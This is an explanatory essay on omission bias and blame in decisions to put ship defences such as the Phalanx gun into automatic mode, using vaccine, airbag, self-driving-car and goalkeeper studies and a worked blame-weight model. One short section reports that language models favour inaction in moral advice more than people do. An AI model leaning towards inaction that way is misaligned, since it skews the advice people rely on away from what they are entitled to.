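# Omission bias and blame in decisions to automate defences under threat

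## What does an official compare when deciding whether to automate a defence?

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from not acting (omission) as less wrong or less blameworthy than equal harm from acting (commission). It may matter a good deal when military officials decide whether to let a machine defend people without waiting for a human to approve each shot. An official compares two possible losses. One is an enemy loss, in which an enemy inflicts harm that a faster or more automatic defence might have prevented. The other is an own-system failure, in which the defender's automated system does the harm, for instance by firing on a friendly or civilian aircraft.

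A machine's mistake and a successful enemy attack can kill the same number of people, but officials, and the superiors, courts and voters who judge them, may still hold the two to different standards. This could distort the decision in either direction. An official who fears blame for the machine's mistakes may keep a defence so slow that people die, while one who fears blame for a successful attack may switch on an automated defence that kills more people than it saves. Both would be practising blame avoidance, which means choosing a policy to reduce the blame one expects, even if the results are worse.

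### A gun with a switch

This choice arises on a small scale with close-in weapon systems, which most large modern warships carry as a last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past everything else. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that engineers built these systems to respond faster than a human can. The most widely deployed model is the Phalanx, a 20 mm Gatling gun with its own radar. According to the U.S. Navy, it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire on a target, then assess whether the target has been destroyed, without help from the ship's other systems.

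How much the gun does by itself depends on its setting. In automatic mode, its computer identifies the threat and opens fire. In manual mode, the computer identifies the threat and recommends firing, but a crew member has to fire. In standby, the gun has power but will not fire by itself.

An official deciding whether to automate a defence compares a possible failure of their own system with a possible loss to enemy attack. The Phalanx gun is built to react faster than a human can, but records from the U.S. Navy (2018) show that the frigate USS Stark's Phalanx was in standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain said the gun was kept out of automatic mode because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile.

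### Who approves the shot

Officials have more than two options, because a person can have any of several roles in the decision to fire. The standard American definitions of these roles come from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons.

When a human must approve each shot, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon is "semi-autonomous" under the directive, though it may still find and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the munition to its target. A Phalanx in manual mode is an example.

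Under human supervision with a veto, the weapon selects and engages targets without prior approval unless an operator stops it. Its design must let the operator break off an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive calls this "operator-supervised". A Phalanx in automatic mode qualifies if someone at a console can halt it, though a veto is probably of little use when an engagement lasts only a few seconds.

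Full autonomy removes the supervisor as well, so nobody can intervene once someone has activated the weapon. Such weapons have already been used. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier, and that such machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

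Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the two phrases roughly to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. It also makes a point that matters more for officials: engineering does not settle the level of control. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, yet its operators make the final call on whether to strike, because that is how the company and its customers have chosen to run it. Somebody decides how much of a machine's autonomy to use, and that person can expect to answer for the decision. (The definitions themselves may change. A presidential memorandum of 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days.)

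### Four outcomes

For a single patrol, the official who picks the gun's setting faces four broad outcomes.

| Outcome | Gun on standby or manual | Gun on automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Attack stopped | No loss; the crew reacted in time | No loss; the gun fired by itself |
| Attack missed | Enemy loss, which looks like an omission | Enemy loss, and perhaps a fault in the defender's system too |
| Friend or civilian hit | A mistake by the crew | Own-system failure, which looks like a commission |
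| Nothing happens | No loss | No loss |

The bottom row is by far the most common outcome, but the official learns almost nothing from it. A hundred quiet patrols on standby are consistent with a wise decision and with a reckless one that no attack has yet tested. The top row is not much more informative. When an automatic gun destroys a missile, nobody can be sure that the crew would have failed to do so by hand, so the number of lives saved by automation remains an estimate. In the two middle rows, people die and an inquiry follows, so an official who is concerned about blame has good reason to think mainly about those.

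### Acts, omissions and the default setting

Suppose a ship's gun is normally on standby. If the captain leaves it there and a missile kills sailors, the captain seems to have let the deaths happen. If the captain orders automatic mode and the gun destroys an airliner, the captain seems to have caused the deaths, because they followed from an order and the turn of a switch. If omission bias affects either the captain or the people judging the captain, it favours standby.

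If the navy instead issues the gun in automatic mode and expects crews to keep it there, a captain has to give an order to take it out of automatic. If a missile then gets through, the deaths follow from that order. A captain who leaves the gun in automatic has only followed the fleet's normal practice, even if the gun then fires on an airliner. The switch positions and the victims are the same as before, but omission bias would now favour automation, because turning automatic mode off is the act and leaving it on is the omission.

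The reversal is only partial, however. Changing the default changes which decision looks like an act, but the defender's own gun still kills the passengers, and people may object to that whatever the default is. This dislike of being harmed by one's own protector is separate from the dislike of acting. Both favour standby when it is the default, but when automatic mode is the default, the dislike of acting favours leaving it on.

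Approval rules can create defaults, just as console settings can. Under the Pentagon's directive, most autonomous weapons need the approval of two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a similar set of approvals before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt from this review, provided they select materiel targets such as missiles, not people. The rules therefore make it easier to leave things as they are for most autonomous weapons, but lean somewhat towards automation for a ship's gun.

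### When the machine fails to fire

One case fits neither category neatly, which is when the gun is in automatic mode but doesn't fire at an incoming missile, or fires and misses. This is an enemy loss because the enemy inflicted the harm, but it is also a fault of the system the official chose to rely on. People may blame the enemy, the manufacturer, the crew who maintained the gun or the official who trusted it, and the facts often allow more than one reading. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reported that after the attack on the Stark, the captain blamed radars and electronics that had not worked as advertised, contradicting the Navy's findings against the command.

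The Department of Defense defines a failure as any loss of intended function, with possible causes including operator error, bad software, and enemy jamming and decoys. Under this definition, if a decoy draws the gun's fire while the real missile gets through, that counts as a system failure as well as an enemy success.

But the directive's guidelines aim at failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. A gun that never fires cannot cause one. The directive seems to recognise this problem, since it adds that minimising failure must be compatible with the mission and does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging. Its testing rules also require weapons to work against an enemy who adapts. Still, it defines a term for force against the wrong target but none for failing to stop an attack. This slightly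 favours keeping defences manual, although the directive's review procedure favours automation for ships.

### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an attack comes on 1 patrol in 200. It kills 20 people under manual control, because the crew often reacts too late, and 4 under automatic mode. Suppose also that automatic mode wrongly kills 20 people on 1 patrol in 500, and that manual control never does.

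Expected deaths per patrol are 20/200 = 0.10 under manual control and 4/200 + 20/500 = 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 under automatic mode, so automating saves 0.04 lives per patrol on average.

An official may still keep the gun in manual to avoid blame. Automation prevents 0.08 enemy-inflicted deaths per patrol (0.10 less 0.02) but adds 0.04 own-system deaths. It therefore increases the total blame the official expects if each own-system death would bring more than twice as much blame as each enemy-inflicted one (0.08/0.04 = 2).

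If the gun were more dangerous to bystanders and wrongly killed 20 people on 1 patrol in 200, automatic mode would cause 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 deaths per patrol, more than manual control. An official would still choose automatic mode if they counted each death caused by the gun as less than 0.8 of a death caused by the enemy (0.08/0.10). They might weigh deaths this way if they expected the public to forgive an accident in wartime but not an undefended ship.

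| Deaths per 1,000 patrols | Manual | Automatic, wrongful shots on 1 patrol in 500 | Automatic, wrongful shots on 1 patrol in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From enemy attacks | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| From the ship's own gun | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 120 |

The worse rate could come from the same gun in a more crowded place. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader who opposes taking humans out of lethal decisions in ground combat, grants that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as the open ocean. A ship that sails from there into a strait under a busy air route may move from the middle column to the right-hand one with no change to its software.

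### The blame-weight rule

The example follows a general rule. Some notation:

- *E* is the number of enemy-inflicted deaths per patrol that automation avoids.
- *S* is the number of own-system deaths per patrol that automation adds.
- *w*(E) and *w*(S) are the blame weights, meaning how heavily each kind of death counts in the blame that the official expects.

The official automates if

*E* × *w*(E) > *S* × *w*(S).

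Only the ratio of the weights matters. Write *r* for *w*(S)/*w*(E), so that *r* = 3 means that an own-system death brings three times the blame of an enemy-inflicted one. The official then automates whenever *E*/*S* is greater than *r*. An official who simply wanted the fewest deaths would set *r* at 1 and automate whenever *E* is greater than *S*. (Whether the fewest deaths is the right aim is a further, moral question.)

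Uneven weights lead to a worse decision only when *E*/*S* falls between 1 and *r*. With *r* = 3, an official will wrongly reject a defence that avoids two enemy-inflicted deaths for each death it causes, but will still accept one that avoids ten. The bias changes decisions about systems whose benefits and harms are fairly close, but not about very good or very bad ones.

In the example, 0.02 deaths per patrol come from attacks that the automatic gun did not fully stop. The calculation above counted these deaths as enemy-inflicted, but if the official expects people to blame the machine for them, they get the heavier own-system weight. Automatic mode then has 0.06 deaths at that weight, against 0.10 at the enemy weight under manual control, and the official refuses to automate once *r* passes about 1.67 instead of 2. Blaming the machine for attacks it fails to stop, as well as for its wrongful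 shots, makes automation harder to choose even though the number of deaths is the same.

The example also assumes, too generously, that manual control never kills the wrong people. Ramos describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. Suppose that the ship's crew, firing by hand, would wrongly kill 20 people on 1 patrol in 1,000. That is 0.02 deaths per patrol, so in the first version of the example automation adds 0.02 wrongful deaths rather than 0.04. If the official expects equal blame for a crew's mistake and a machine's, the ratio at which refusal begins rises from 2 to 4. *S* should therefore measure only the deaths that automation adds, because an official who counts every death from the machine will refuse too often.

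The rule also treats blame as proportional to deaths, which is surely a simplification. The deaths from one destroyed airliner may bring far more blame than the same number spread over several years.

A bigger difficulty is that one cannot infer an official's weights from the choice alone. *E* depends on how often attacks come, which nobody knows well in advance. In the first version of the example, automatic mode saves lives overall only if an attack comes on more than 1 patrol in 400. An official who weighs all deaths equally but expects an attack on 1 patrol in 500 will keep the gun in manual. So will an official who expects one on 1 patrol in 200 but gives own-system deaths three times the weight. Both give the same order, but only the second shows any distortion. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know how often each expected attacks, or must run an experiment in which the odds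 are fixed and known to all participants.

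## Do people judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting?

Since about 1990, psychologists have run experiments with fixed and known odds, though these involve vaccines rather than guns. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 20 people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu completely, but its side effects could also kill. Participants marked the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own one-year-old, and the highest at which they would support a law requiring vaccination. Someone who wanted only to minimise deaths would accept any rate up to 9 in 10,000. The average answers were about 5.5 in 10,000 for the participant's own child and 5.8 for the law.

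Under the blame-weight rule, participants chose as if a death from the vaccine counted about 1.8 times as much as a death from the flu (10/5.5). That figure is probably too high, because the scale stopped at 10 and confusion or general caution could only pull the average down. In another version of the question, the vaccine caused no deaths but sometimes failed, so some vaccinated children still died of flu. The average for one's own child rose to 7.1, although the number of deaths at each point on the scale was the same in both versions. The ratio of the two averages, 7.1/5.5 or about 1.3, is a fairer estimate of the extra weight people gave to deaths the vaccine itself caused.

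A vaccine that fails resembles an automatic gun that misses a missile, while a vaccine with fatal side effects resembles a gun that destroys an airliner. If people judge guns as they judge vaccines, wrongful shots will count most heavily against automation, and missed missiles somewhat less. (Part of the reaction may be the separate dislike of being harmed by one's own protector.)

| What participants knew about the vaccine | Highest accepted death rate, own child | Highest accepted death rate, law |
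|---|---|---|
| It never kills but sometimes fails | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Its side effects can kill | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Its side effects can kill only 1 child in 100, and no available test identifies them | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a body chemical as the explanation | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The bottom two rows concern missing information. Participants became more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that only some children were vulnerable to the vaccine, even though nobody could find out which ones and the rates they were comparing did not change. Learning the same about the flu had no significant effect. An official might react similarly on hearing that a gun's computer misreads certain aircraft in conditions that engineers have not yet identified. The official would probably be more reluctant to switch on that gun than one whose errors look random, even if its overall error rate were no worse.

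None of these ratios should be used directly in a calculation about ships. In a later experiment, Ritov and Baron reversed the question and asked 40 people how deadly a flu would have to be before they would give a vaccine that kills 10 in 100,000. The average answer was 2,584 in 100,000, which implies a ratio of more than 250. A few extreme answers can produce an average that high, but the contrast with the ratio of 1.8 suggests that people do not weigh harm from acting against harm from not acting at a stable rate.

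Ritov and Baron cite an argument from the early 1970s that government officials could justify not seeding a hurricane, even though seeding would reduce the total damage. The reason given was that seeding would also change who suffered the damage, and officials would then be "responsible" to those people.

### Judging what someone else did

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked 57 students to judge another person's conduct, much as an inquiry does. In one story, John, a tennis player, knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing when the opponent orders it anyway. John's intention and the opponent's stomach ache are the same in both cases. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and the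 police fine an innocent driver.

About two-thirds of the students (65% in the tennis player case, 68% in the witness case) rated the omissions as less bad than the commissions. Only one student rated an omission as worse. Among those who drew a distinction, the average gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale, but individual gaps ranged from 1 to 70 points.

Another of their experiments put 48 participants in the position of the decision maker. An infection had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Participants rated treating and doing nothing from the viewpoint of a physician, a patient and a public health official, then did the same with the two risks swapped. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating, averaged over both sets of odds. The gap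 was 23 points for the official, 14 for the patient and 11 for the physician, but these differences between roles were not statistically significant.

The bias rarely changed which option participants preferred. When treatment was safer, they rated the official's decision to treat at about 46 on average and the decision to do nothing at about −38. They preferred doing nothing in 13% of these comparisons, and preferred the more dangerous action in only 2% when the odds were reversed. The treatment prevents 20 injuries for every 15 it causes, so only the 13% of answers that favoured doing nothing implied that an injury caused by treatment counts more than 1.33 times as much as one it prevents. One participant who preferred to do nothing conceded that treatment was slightly safer, "but the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred."

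Spranca and colleagues note that most participants in most of their experiments drew no distinction between acts and omissions. The minority who do draw one can still affect a decision to automate defences if the official making it is among them or expects them to be vocal.

### How large is the effect?

The students in the 1991 study saw the different endings side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 American online participants, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. They preregistered the study by publishing their plan before collecting data. Their design is closer to the position of an inquiry, which usually considers a single incident.

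Participants still judged harmful actions as more immoral than equally harmful omissions. The difference is measured by *d*, the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of ratings). For immorality, *d* was 0.45 in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. Participants also awarded the victim more money when the harm came from an action, with *d* between 0.40 and 0.53. In the witness story, whether the harm actually occurred had about as large an effect as whether the witness caused it by acting or by not acting. Participants judged the witness more harshly if the police fined the innocent driver than if they fined the guilty one.

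Results from other studies vary widely. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, gave an early pooled estimate of 0.80 and found that 94% of the variation between studies was beyond what chance would produce. Their finished meta-analysis, published in 2022, covers 49 effects in 21 samples from 13 articles. It found an overall effect of *g* = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), where *g* is *d* with a small correction for sample size. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.45 means that the average judge of a harmful act is harsher than about 67% of the people who judge an equally harmful omission. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 56% to 78%, so the true effect could be slight or fairly large.

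Effects were stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Tests for publication bias, which arises when journals favour striking results over null ones, were mixed. Some pointed to bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it.

The vaccine studies have drawn the most criticism. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), Connolly and Reb doubted that the reluctance they recorded showed a general preference for inaction, and their participants leaned towards vaccination. Critics have also objected that participants had to weigh unfamiliar probabilities, when a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would have been clearer. The replication by Jamison and colleagues is better evidence for a general bias than the original vaccine results, because its tennis and witness stories avoid both the probabilities and the politics of vaccines.

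People also show the bias when it costs them money. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, had groups of five play a game in which one player could gain 40 units by making a victim lose 120. Two others could undo the victim's loss if they gave up 40 units between them. If they didn't, a bystander could propose fines, which the victim could accept or reject, and the two shared the cost. Punishers fined the player who took the money more than the players who let the loss stand. This held even in a version where two players had to take and only one could repair the loss, so fining the single omitter was the cheaper way to prevent harm. But many punishers fined omitters too, especially those who thought it equally fair to punish both.

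### Did the captain cause the deaths?

One explanation for the bias is that people see acts as causes and omissions as background. In the tennis story, of the 26 students who showed the bias and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that John played a greater part when he recommended the dressing and that this justified the harsher rating. One student said that when John stays silent he "doesn't plant the seed".

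People also consider whether the harm would have happened without the person there. Spranca and colleagues described a soldier who wants to avoid a difficult mission and so lets a radio message go astray. He either leaves an antenna pointing the wrong way or keeps standing where his body blocks it. Both are omissions, but 14 of 27 participants thought blocking the antenna was worse, because the message would have got through if he had been somewhere else.

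On this reasoning, a captain who leaves a gun on standby receives little blame, because an enemy fired the missile and would have done so whoever was in command. Perceived causation therefore discourages automation, and its effect is stronger than in the tennis story because an enemy attacker is a far more obvious culprit than a diner who picks the wrong dressing.

People consult norms, such as duties, when they decide which omissions count as causes. Handfield and colleagues show this with the example of plants that die because nobody watered them. Everybody in the world failed to water them, but people single out Bob if he had promised to do it. Similarly, thousands of people failed to stop the missile, but stopping it was the captain's job, so the captain's omission will look much more like a cause than a passer-by's. The enemy remains a cause as well.

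### Did the captain mean it?

Observers also tend to see harm as more intentional when it results from an act than from an omission. In the replication, participants thought that John and the witness intended the harm more when they acted (*d* = 0.28 for John and 0.58 for the witness), even though participants were told what each of them wanted. In real life, people often fail to act because they are unaware or not paying attention, so it is usually sensible to infer less intention from an omission.

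Spranca and colleagues tried to hold intention constant in another version of the tennis story, in which John is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it. Of the 33 participants who agreed that John's intention was the same either way, 10 still thought it worse to speak, and none thought it worse to stay silent. That is a smaller share than in the first experiment, which asked the question differently. Inferred intention may therefore explain part of the bias, but not all of it.

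Inferred intent should account for less of the difference in blame when the person judged is an official. The captain wants neither the sailors nor the passengers to die, so observers have no malice to infer in either case. An inquiry can also often establish from a warship's orders, logs and witnesses that a captain considered automatic mode and decided against it, which makes the omission hard to pass off as thoughtlessness.

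However, knowing the outcome may count against the official who automates. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, described a manager who changes a production process. Participants preferred changing the process to leaving it alone when the manager did not know how things would turn out, but judged the change worse than inaction once the manager learned that the rejected option would have done better. Everyone knows that holding fire would have been better after a gun hits an airliner, but nobody can be certain that automatic mode would have stopped a missile that got through.

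### What was the captain supposed to do?

Most societies have more rules against doing harm than requiring people to prevent it. Several of the students excused John because it was not his responsibility to warn an opponent about salad dressing. That excuse does not apply to an official who has a duty to protect people.

Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social roles and the moral judgment of acts and omissions*, ran three experiments that varied how the wrongdoer and the victim were related, for instance as friends or strangers, or as superior and equal. Participants judged acts as worse than omissions overall, but the gap was smaller when the wrongdoer's role carried more responsibility. In those cases, participants seemed to look mainly at the outcome. This is probably the most relevant finding for a ship's captain. The 2022 meta-analysis also found some evidence that responsibility matters,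 but the result depended on the statistical model.

Holding a position of responsibility may sometimes reverse the bias. Ritov and Baron refer to a 1989 study in which people favoured action when the decision maker held such a position. Seniority can also affect blame. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, gave 209 people a story in which a manager and a technician agree to install a cheap part that harms the environment. Participants blamed the manager more than the technician, even when the technician made the decision. When the part happened to help the environment, they praised the technician more. The story involves an act, not an omission, but the finding suggests that a senior officer who leaves the gun's setting to the crew will still be blamed.

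In further experiments, published as *Status-quo and omission bias* (1992), Ritov and Baron described situations that would change unless somebody stepped in, to separate doing nothing from keeping things as they are. They concluded that people cared more about whether someone had to act than about whether things stayed the same. So if a gun switched to automatic mode by default whenever its radar detected a threat, and the crew had to intervene to prevent this, omission bias would favour letting it switch.

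### When standing still is the mistake

In some jobs, people expect action and find fault with anyone who does nothing. The best-known example is the football goalkeeper facing a penalty, who has to choose a move before seeing clearly where the ball will go. In *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2005) analysed 286 penalties from top leagues and championships and calculated that goalkeepers would do best to stay in the centre of the goal. But the goalkeepers dived to one side 94% of the time, according to Thompson (2008) in *Goalkeeper Science*.

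Bar-Eli and colleagues explain this as omission bias in reverse. They argue that because goalkeepers normally jump, one who stands still and concedes feels worse than one who dives the wrong way. They also surveyed 32 leading goalkeepers. The British Psychological Society reports that 15 of them said their position would affect how bad they felt about conceding, and that 11 of those 15 (only about a third of all the goalkeepers surveyed) would feel worse if they had stayed in the centre.

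The claim that goalkeepers make a mistake is disputed. *Should I stay or should I go?* reanalyses the same penalties, adds 1,043 from the German Bundesliga, and concludes that the finding of an action bias is wrong. Even if the original advice to stay in the centre is good against today's kickers, it may be poor once they notice and aim for the sides. The same applies to a navy whose enemy learns how its guns behave.

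The survey suggests that some goalkeepers would feel worse about standing still, and a commander could be in a similar position. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, argue that people react most strongly to departures from the norm, whether acts or omissions. They describe an experiment in which an earlier loss changed what people expected. After the loss, people regretted a bad outcome from doing nothing at least as much as one from acting. A captain who leaves the gun on standby in a quiet year follows normal practice, but doing the same a week after a missile has hit another ship in the fleet may look negligent. The bias would then favour automatic mode.

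### Advice from language models

Officials may also consult language models about such decisions. Cheung and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that language models show a stronger omission bias in their moral advice than people do, favouring inaction more often. If standby is the default, an official who asked a model about automatic mode would probably get more support for standby than a human adviser would give. Models released since then may behave differently.

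### Students, online volunteers and officials

Almost all of this evidence comes from lay people who read short stories. Spranca and colleagues recruited students with posters and paid them about five dollars an hour, and Jamison and colleagues used an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants who imagined being a public health official had no training for the role and no career at stake. The goalkeepers are the main exception, and their alleged bias is towards action.

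The stories also leave out part of the official's problem, because the meta-analysis excluded studies in which acting would harm one group and not acting would harm another. The captain faces that choice, since the missile threatens the crew and the gun threatens airline passengers. The vaccine law and hurricane cases are closer to it, but the vaccine figures come from 20 people.

The evidence probably applies more to the people who judge officials than to the officials. Voters and jurors are also lay people, and like the participants who read about John, they often learn about an incident from a short account written afterwards. A study of parents, *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, suggests how other people's judgements could affect a decision. Parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority and expected more blame if a vaccine they had chosen caused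 side effects.

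## Is harm from a protective system judged worse than harm from the danger it guards against?

When a vaccine kills a child, the parent who chose it has caused harm by acting. The child has also died from something meant to keep them safe, and many people find that worse than a death from the disease. Psychologists call this betrayal aversion, a stronger dislike of harm from something meant to protect than of equal harm from the danger it guards against.

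Betrayal aversion and omission bias often lead people towards the same choice, such as refusing a vaccine or leaving a gun on standby. To tell the two apart, researchers have to remove the option of doing nothing, or compare two harmful devices, only one of which is meant to protect people. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff did both in experiments published in 2003.

### Smoke alarms, refrigerators and airbags

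*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants considered punitive damages (a payment meant to punish, on top of any compensation) for the victims of a fire. Participants awarded damages more often, and in larger amounts, when a smoke alarm had caused the fire than when a refrigerator had. Each appliance started a fire, so the distinction between acts and omissions cannot explain the difference.

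Participants judged people in a similar way. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) reports that they saw treason by a military officer as a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor, because the officer has a duty to protect. A captain has that duty too, so betrayal aversion doesn't always favour standby. If sailors die because their captain left the gun on standby, their families may feel betrayed by the captain, much as the relatives of people killed by the gun may feel betrayed by the navy.

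The best-known of the 2003 experiments asked people to choose between two equally priced cars with different airbags. In a serious accident, the driver of one car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. The driver of the other had a 1% chance of dying from the impact, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would deploy with enough force to kill someone who would otherwise have survived.

| Deaths per 10,000 serious accidents | First car | Second car |
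|---|---|---|
| From the crash | 200 | 100 |
| From the airbag | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 101 |

More than two-thirds of participants chose a car with a 2% risk of death over one with a 1.01% risk that included a small chance of being killed by the airbag. People who compared the same two risks with no mention of a dangerous airbag preferred the lower one, so the participants had not misread the numbers. They also had to pick one of the cars, so they could not avoid acting.

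The result was similar for other products. The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011) describes a version with smoke alarms, in which the better alarm's wiring occasionally started fires. The risks were the same as for the cars, and most participants again chose the option with the higher total risk.

The second airbag prevents 100 deaths for each one it causes, so under the blame-weight rule, someone who picks the first car gives one death from the airbag more weight than 100 deaths from the crash. This is far more than the ratio of about 1.8 in the first vaccine experiment. An official who weighed deaths like those who picked the first car would reject a gun that saves 90 people for each one it kills.

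However, these participants may have been refusing any risk from the airbag rather than applying a ratio. In Time's *Why People Reject Things That Keep Them Safe*, Gershoff and Koehler say that people "will reject these options outright" instead of weighing costs and benefits. If so, cutting the airbag's risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 might make little difference, although under the blame-weight rule it should make the second car ten times easier to accept. One pair of risks is not enough to distinguish a very heavy weight from a flat refusal. The difference matters to a navy because engineers can make a gun's wrongful shots rarer but can hardly promise to eliminate them.

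### When the airbag fails to open

Gershoff and Koehler (2011, *Safety First?*) ran five studies, each with 120 to 246 participants, to look for conditions that would weaken the aversion.

The first study kept the same two cars and risks but varied the reason for the extra 0.01%. Some participants learned that the force of the airbag could kill the driver, and others that the airbag might fail to open. Those who heard about the forceful airbag were more likely to choose the car with the 2% risk. People were therefore put off less by a protective device's omission than by its action, even though they faced the same choice in both cases. This matches the vaccine experiments, in which people minded failures less than fatal side effects.

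Gershoff and Koehler attribute this to emotion, arguing that an omission provokes a weaker reaction. Perceived causation would explain it about as well. When an airbag fails to deploy, the crash kills the driver, and people may not see the airbag as a cause.

Under either explanation, missed attacks would count only partly against an automatic gun. In the worked example, the ratio of weights at which an official refuses to automate would then be between 1.67 and 2.

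The other four studies found that:

- Positive imagery made people more willing to choose the safer option despite its small risk of betrayal.
- Graphs of the risks also helped, though people who saw them still showed some aversion to an airbag that could kill by its own force.
- People who were choosing for somebody else were more likely to pick the car with the lower total risk.
- People who scored high on a test of intuitive thinking were the most likely to avoid the safer product.

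The result on choosing for others differs from what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicted in 2005, which was that people would show much the same aversion when they bought safety devices for friends or relatives. It is also the closest to an official's situation, because an official who automates a defence is mostly deciding about other people's lives. Officials can also ask their staff for graphs and take time to think. If they respond as the participants did, their betrayal aversion should be weaker than that of the people they protect, and they should be more willing to automate.

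The participants did not have to defend their choice to the driver's family, though. An official who feels little betrayal aversion may still expect to defend the decision to people who feel it strongly.

### Does a machine have to be safer than a person?

The smoke alarm and refrigerator in the fire experiment are both machines, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would be more forgiving of a human protector. Shariff and colleagues tested this with self-driving cars in three preregistered studies with 4,566 American participants in total. They asked some participants how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked others the same about a human driver from a ride-hailing company.

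In the first study, only 11% of participants would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. This result alone doesn't show a bias against machines, because most participants also thought they were excellent drivers. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Someone who believes that has little reason to ride in a car that is only slightly safer than average, whether a person or a machine is driving.

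In the third study, participants on average wanted a human driver to be safer than about 68% of drivers, but a self-driving car to be safer than about 79%. A self-driving car that was safer than 75% of drivers would therefore fall short of their average standard for self-driving cars, even though it would meet the one for human drivers.

The researchers also tried to lower these demands by telling half the participants in the third study that people tend to overrate their own abilities, including their driving. These participants then rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers on average, compared with 73% among the rest. They also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not fall significantly. If gun crews react similarly, persuading them that they are slower or less accurate than they think will not be enough to make them trust automatic mode.

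Shariff and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. They cite earlier research in which people were more averse when they felt they had less control. A veto over each engagement might therefore make an automatic gun more acceptable, even if there were too little time for the veto to be of much practical use.

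Not everybody judged the machine more harshly. In the second study, 19 of the 449 people asked about a self-driving car would ride in one even if it were among the least safe 1% of drivers, compared with one of the 447 asked about a human driver. The researchers suspect that the 19 were enthusiasts for the technology. A navy may have such enthusiasts too, and if one of them sets the policy, it could err towards too much automation.

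The surveys are also a limited guide to current opinion. Participants imagined cars that few of them had ridden in, and the researchers ran the third study in May 2018, about two months after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The researchers note that passengers' fear often gives way to comfort, and sometimes to excessive trust, soon after they get in.

High safety standards can lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate from RAND, an American research organisation, that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. A navy that waits for a nearly perfect gun takes a similar risk. But people die on the roads every day, whereas a navy may go years without an attack, so its delay may seem harmless until one comes.

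### Can a machine betray anyone?

Economists use "betrayal aversion" in a narrower sense that requires another person. In a typical experiment, one player can take a modest sure payment or trust a second player, who then either shares a larger sum fairly or keeps most of it. In another version, chance decides the outcome, with the same payoffs and odds. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) ran such experiments in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and found that people were less willing to take the risk when a person decided the outcome.

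The difference can be small, and it varies between people. Aimone and colleagues had 56 students play both versions. On average, they wanted odds of at least 53.5% of a fair outcome before trusting a person, and 49.4% before relying on chance. About 45% wanted better odds from the person, but 32% wanted better odds from chance.

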